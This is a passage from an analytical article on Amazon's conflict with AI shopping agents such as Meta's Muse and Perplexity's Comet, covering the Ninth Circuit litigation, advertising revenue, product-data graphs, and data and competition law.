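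Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, thinks Amazon is making a mistake. In 凤凰网's *亚马逊封禁AI代理Grok Bot 马斯克快速回应* (2026) ("Amazon bans the AI agent Grok Bot, Musk responds quickly"), he calls the ban the only chance he can think of for Amazon's competitors to grow quickly. If the owner of the Ostrel 40 asks Muse for a filter, Muse can buy Shop D's for $17 but can't choose Amazon's. Amazon loses little here, because its filter costs $22 and a careful agent would have passed it over anyway. It could lose more on products it sells at the lowest price.

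### The suit against Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed to use the store. Perplexity declined to add a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

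The outcome so far has depended on how Comet works. If a shopper asks it to find an OF-4 on Amazon, the browser on the shopper's computer loads the page. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, such as where to click. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. To win, it had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that threatened its advertising, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

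On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" for Amazon's claim and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy the Amazon data those agents had collected. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

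Three appeals judges threw out the injunction on 4 August. They reasoned that the law applies to a person who accesses a computer, and that this person is the shopper because the assistant is a tool. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make shoppers criminally liable for using an AI browser. Civil-liberties groups, including the ACLU, had urged the court to reject that interpretation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

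Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. The August ruling stayed in place, and the suit remained unfinished because the appeals judges had sent it back to the lower court.

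The judges kept their ruling narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." An agent that contacts Amazon directly from its developer's servers might get a different result. Ropes & Gray also note that Amazon can still enforce its terms of service, and that a website can sue for breach of contract or unfair competition.

The decision also does not require Amazon to give agents access. Ten days after the court's refusal, Amazon blocked Muse with a notice that cited its conditions of use.

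### Whether Amazon follows its own rule

When Amazon blocked Muse, it said that outside shopping apps should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to take part, 凤凰网 reports. Amazon's own software has not always met that standard. Its Buy for Me agent placed orders with small shops that had never agreed to take part, and the World Product Graph would involve crawling other retailers' websites.

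Amazon doesn't seem to have answered this charge directly. It could argue that reading a public product page is less intrusive than entering a customer's account, where an agent may find addresses, past orders and saved payment cards. It could also point out that it removes shops from Buy for Me when they object, whereas Meta refused to remove Amazon from Muse.

The defence is stronger for crawling than for Buy for Me, which uses a customer's details to check out at another shop. A shop also can't object until it discovers that Amazon has included it, and several owners found out from unexpected orders. Meta could defend Muse in much the same way, since Muse buys only what a customer has asked for and Amazon gets the sale.

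The charge may be premature for the World Product Graph, because Reuters couldn't determine whether Amazon would ask permission before crawling. If Amazon did ask, and left out the shops that refused, it would be following the rule it wants Meta to follow.

### How an agent can reduce advertising income

Both companies earn money when shoppers look at products, as well as when they buy them. In 2025, Amazon's advertising revenue was nearly $70 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported roughly $225 billion from advertising on Google Search and related services. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Amazon's includes advertisements on its video service and Google's includes advertisements for services such as hotels and insurance. Google doesn't publish a separate figure for shopping.

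Shopping agents could reduce Amazon's advertising income even if its sales stay the same. Suppose 1,000 people search Amazon for a vacuum cleaner filter, 50 of them click on a sponsored result, and the advertisers pay $1 a click. Amazon earns $50 from the clicks, in addition to what it earns from selling filters. If agents carry out 400 of those searches and ignore the advertisements, the other 600 produce only 30 clicks at the same rate, and Amazon's advertising income falls to $30.

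Amazon could also lose the sale if an agent compares shops. A person who came to Amazon for the OF-4 might pay $22 without checking other shops, but an agent could check Shop D in seconds.

Herrera describes Muse as a threat to Amazon because it bypasses the advertisements that provide much of the company's profit. This fits Perplexity's accusation, but it doesn't show that Amazon's security concerns are insincere, since Amazon could be acting to protect both security and profit.

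Google is exposed in a different way because it doesn't sell filters itself. If shoppers stop clicking on advertisements, it has no profit from the sale to offset the lost revenue. Muse could also bypass Google by going directly to known shops. In November, according to Productsup, Meta began testing a way for brands to send product feeds to Muse, which would reduce the agent's need for a search engine.

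Advertising may also move to the new tools instead of disappearing. In February, Google began testing a format in AI Mode that shows a shop's discount to people who seem ready to buy. In September, Amazon started a pilot that lets some of its advertisers extend their campaigns to ChatGPT, where it has also bought ads for itself. Amazon's advertising on ChatGPT suggests that it objects less to AI assistants in general than to agents that shop in its store without permission.

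### What Amazon would gain from better research data

The Morgan Stanley figures help explain why Amazon might want data about products it doesn't sell. Online shoppers are more likely to begin their research on Google than on Amazon (57% to 16%), but Amazon is ahead once they know which product they want.

Amazon therefore tends to reach shoppers late, after a Google search has helped them choose. If it persuaded 10 of every 100 shoppers to begin their research on Amazon instead of Google, its share of shoppers starting there would rise from 16% to 26%, an increase of more than 60%. Those shoppers would see Amazon's advertisements while still undecided, when advertisements are most likely to change what they buy.

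Google has the opposite reason to maintain the Shopping Graph. Shoppers already research products on Google, and its checkout and Universal Cart are meant to keep them there until they pay. *Google launches Universal Cart in the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the cart launched there in October and will come next to Canada, Australia and Britain.

On 29 October, Jassy played down the danger from outside agents. Herrera reports that Jassy told analysts few customers buy through them, partly because going straight to a shop is at least as convenient. He also said these agents weren't the reason for Amazon's weaker-than-expected advertising results that quarter.

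He may be right about the present, but Amazon contributes to the problem he described, because an agent that can't buy from Amazon is less convenient for anyone who normally shops there.

Meta's figures suggest that outside agents are still small but growing fast. In October, when Muse was less than two months old, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up, that over a quarter of its users shopped with it, and that the average purchase exceeded $200. If a quarter of those 10 million people each made one $200 purchase, they would spend about $500 million. Amazon says its assistant produced nearly $12 billion in additional sales in a year. Both companies were promoting their products when they gave these figures.

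### Selling the assistant without the data

Amazon sells some of its shopping technology to other retailers. In May 2026, its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), introduced the AWS Agentic Shopping Assistant, which uses the same technology as Alexa for Shopping. According to GeekWire, AWS says a retailer can have an assistant running on its own site in about 60 days.

The fashion brand Kate Spade was an early customer. In April, its parent company, Tapestry, launched a gift adviser that asks about the occasion, the recipient and their style before recommending something. It runs on one of Anthropic's smaller Claude models, and its developers tested it for about two and a half months.

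AWS says retailers keep control of their customer data, product catalogues and business rules. Retailers have reason to want this, since Amazon's store competes with them for customers. The arrangement also means each assistant recommends products from one retailer's stock. An assistant bought by Shop A could answer questions about the Ostrel 40, but it would have no filter to offer and might have no record of the OF-4.

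The World Product Graph could fill that gap, and AWS would be a natural place to sell access to it because Amazon already has the customers and a way to bill them. But there is no report that Amazon has considered this. Some retailers might also hesitate to buy product data from a competitor that had collected it partly from their own websites.

### The argument for a race

The claim that Amazon is racing Google to supply the data behind shopping agents rests on four premises:

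1. Shopping agents need a large store of product data.
2. Such a store is costly to copy.
3. Its owner can set the terms on which agents use it.
4. Amazon means to compete for that position.

The rival reading is that Amazon wants only to improve its own store and assistant. Much of the evidence fits both.

Agents need a way to find products, although a web index may be enough when the product has a distinctive part number. That need doesn't help decide between the readings, because Alexa for Shopping would need the same data as an outside agent. Amazon could want to know which filter fits an Ostrel 40 simply because its customers keep asking.

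Some kinds of data are easier to copy than others. A shop can send the same prices and stock levels to as many platforms as it likes, and more platforms now ask for them. Meta is testing product feeds for Muse, and in November OpenAI introduced tools for brands to manage their feeds in ChatGPT.

Even small companies think they can build a large catalogue. SiliconANGLE's *Channel3 raises $6M to make every product sold on the web discoverable* (2025) describes a start-up that aims eventually to list every product sold online, so that AI agents can find them. The $6 million would be a tiny sum for Google or Amazon, but it paid only for a start on the project, so it doesn't show what a finished catalogue would cost. Accurate links between machines and their parts would probably cost far more per product than a list of prices.

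A company's ability to set terms also depends on where the information comes from. Amazon can keep Muse from buying its $22 filter, because that offer exists only in Amazon's store, but it can't stop Muse from reading Shop D's website. The World Product Graph would consist largely of facts published or supplied by other companies, so if Amazon restricted access to its copy, most agents could go to the original sources. Amazon would have the most control over information it had worked out itself, such as a link between the Ostrel 40 and a filter that no shop describes as compatible.

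Google's position is similar. It decides who can search the Shopping Graph, but Shop D can send its feed to Meta at any time. Google's influence over shops comes from the number of people who search on Google, so shops keep their Merchant Center data up to date.

The premise about Amazon's intentions is the weakest. The passages Reuters quoted from the document are about customers who leave Amazon to do research. Slashdot says the plan is meant to keep "shoppers and AI agents" from turning to Google, Reddit and other sources. Those agents could be outside ones that would consult Amazon instead of Google, but they could equally be Amazon's own assistant, which currently takes some of its information from the web. Slashdot was summarising Reuters, so its exact wording is weak evidence of what Amazon intends.

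Amazon's recent conduct fits the narrower reading somewhat better. A company that hoped to supply every shopping agent would have a reason to stay on good terms with the agents' developers, but Amazon has blocked Meta's agent and sued Perplexity. It might still be keeping agents out only until it has something to sell them. The clearest evidence of that would be published terms, or a price, for outside agents to search the graph.

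Amazon could also use the World Product Graph to compete with Google for shoppers without supplying data to anyone. If the graph led more people to begin their product research on Amazon, Google would lose searches and advertising.

### Limits from data law

*Growing Ecommerce*, a podcast from the advertising software company Smarter Ecommerce, argues that only regulators could realistically stop Google in AI shopping. The law could also affect Amazon, starting with how it collects its data.

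American law gives Amazon some room to crawl. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that copying publicly available data from LinkedIn probably didn't violate the federal hacking law. That decision and the Perplexity ruling make it hard for a shop in the western states to use the law against Amazon's crawler, as long as the crawler reads only public pages. The narrow interpretation that hurt Amazon in August could therefore help it build the World Product Graph.

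Contracts are a greater risk. hiQ, the company that copied the LinkedIn data, later lost because it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray. A shop could try a similar claim against Amazon, but it would have to show that Amazon had accepted its terms.

In the United States, nobody owns the fact that a filter costs $20 or fits an Ostrel 40, but copyright can protect a photograph or a carefully written description. The European Union also lets a company that has invested substantially in a database stop others from copying a substantial part of it. Some retailers could use this right against a crawler, and Google or Amazon might use it to protect a finished product graph.

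### Limits from competition law

The competition case most closely related to the Shopping Graph began long before Google gave the database that name. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own price-comparison service prominently in search results while pushing rival services down. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in September 2024, which ended Google's appeals. Rival services have since sought compensation, and in November 2025 a Berlin court ordered Google to pay one of them, Idealo, about €465 million. Google said it would appeal.

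That case concerned how Google displayed results, not who could use its data. It could matter if AI Mode favoured Google's own shopping service over a rival's, but it doesn't require Google to open the Shopping Graph. Google has not yet named any EU country in its plans for Universal Cart. European law may be part of the reason, but that is a guess.

The American case about Google Search is more relevant to who may use the data. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. In September 2025, he ordered it to give qualified competitors some of its search index and some data about how people use search. Google appealed in January 2026 and the government appealed in February, so the order could still change.

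Search index information shared under the order could help a competitor find shops' product pages, which is the first part of building a product graph. The competitor would still have to read the pages, match the listings and work out which filter fits which machine, and these steps account for most of the cost.

The US Federal Trade Commission and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023 over its treatment of sellers, and the court scheduled the trial for February 2027. They accuse Amazon of using web crawlers to look for lower prices on other sites and of penalising sellers whose goods are cheaper there, for example by making their offers harder to find. Amazon denies that it broke the law.

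A World Product Graph with current prices would make such comparisons much easier. Suppose Shop D sold its filter for $22 on Amazon and $17 on its own website. Once Amazon had matched the two listings, it could tell customers about the cheaper offer, which would make Amazon a better place to research products. Or it could make Shop D's offer on Amazon less visible until the shop changed one of its prices, which is close to what the government already accuses Amazon of doing.
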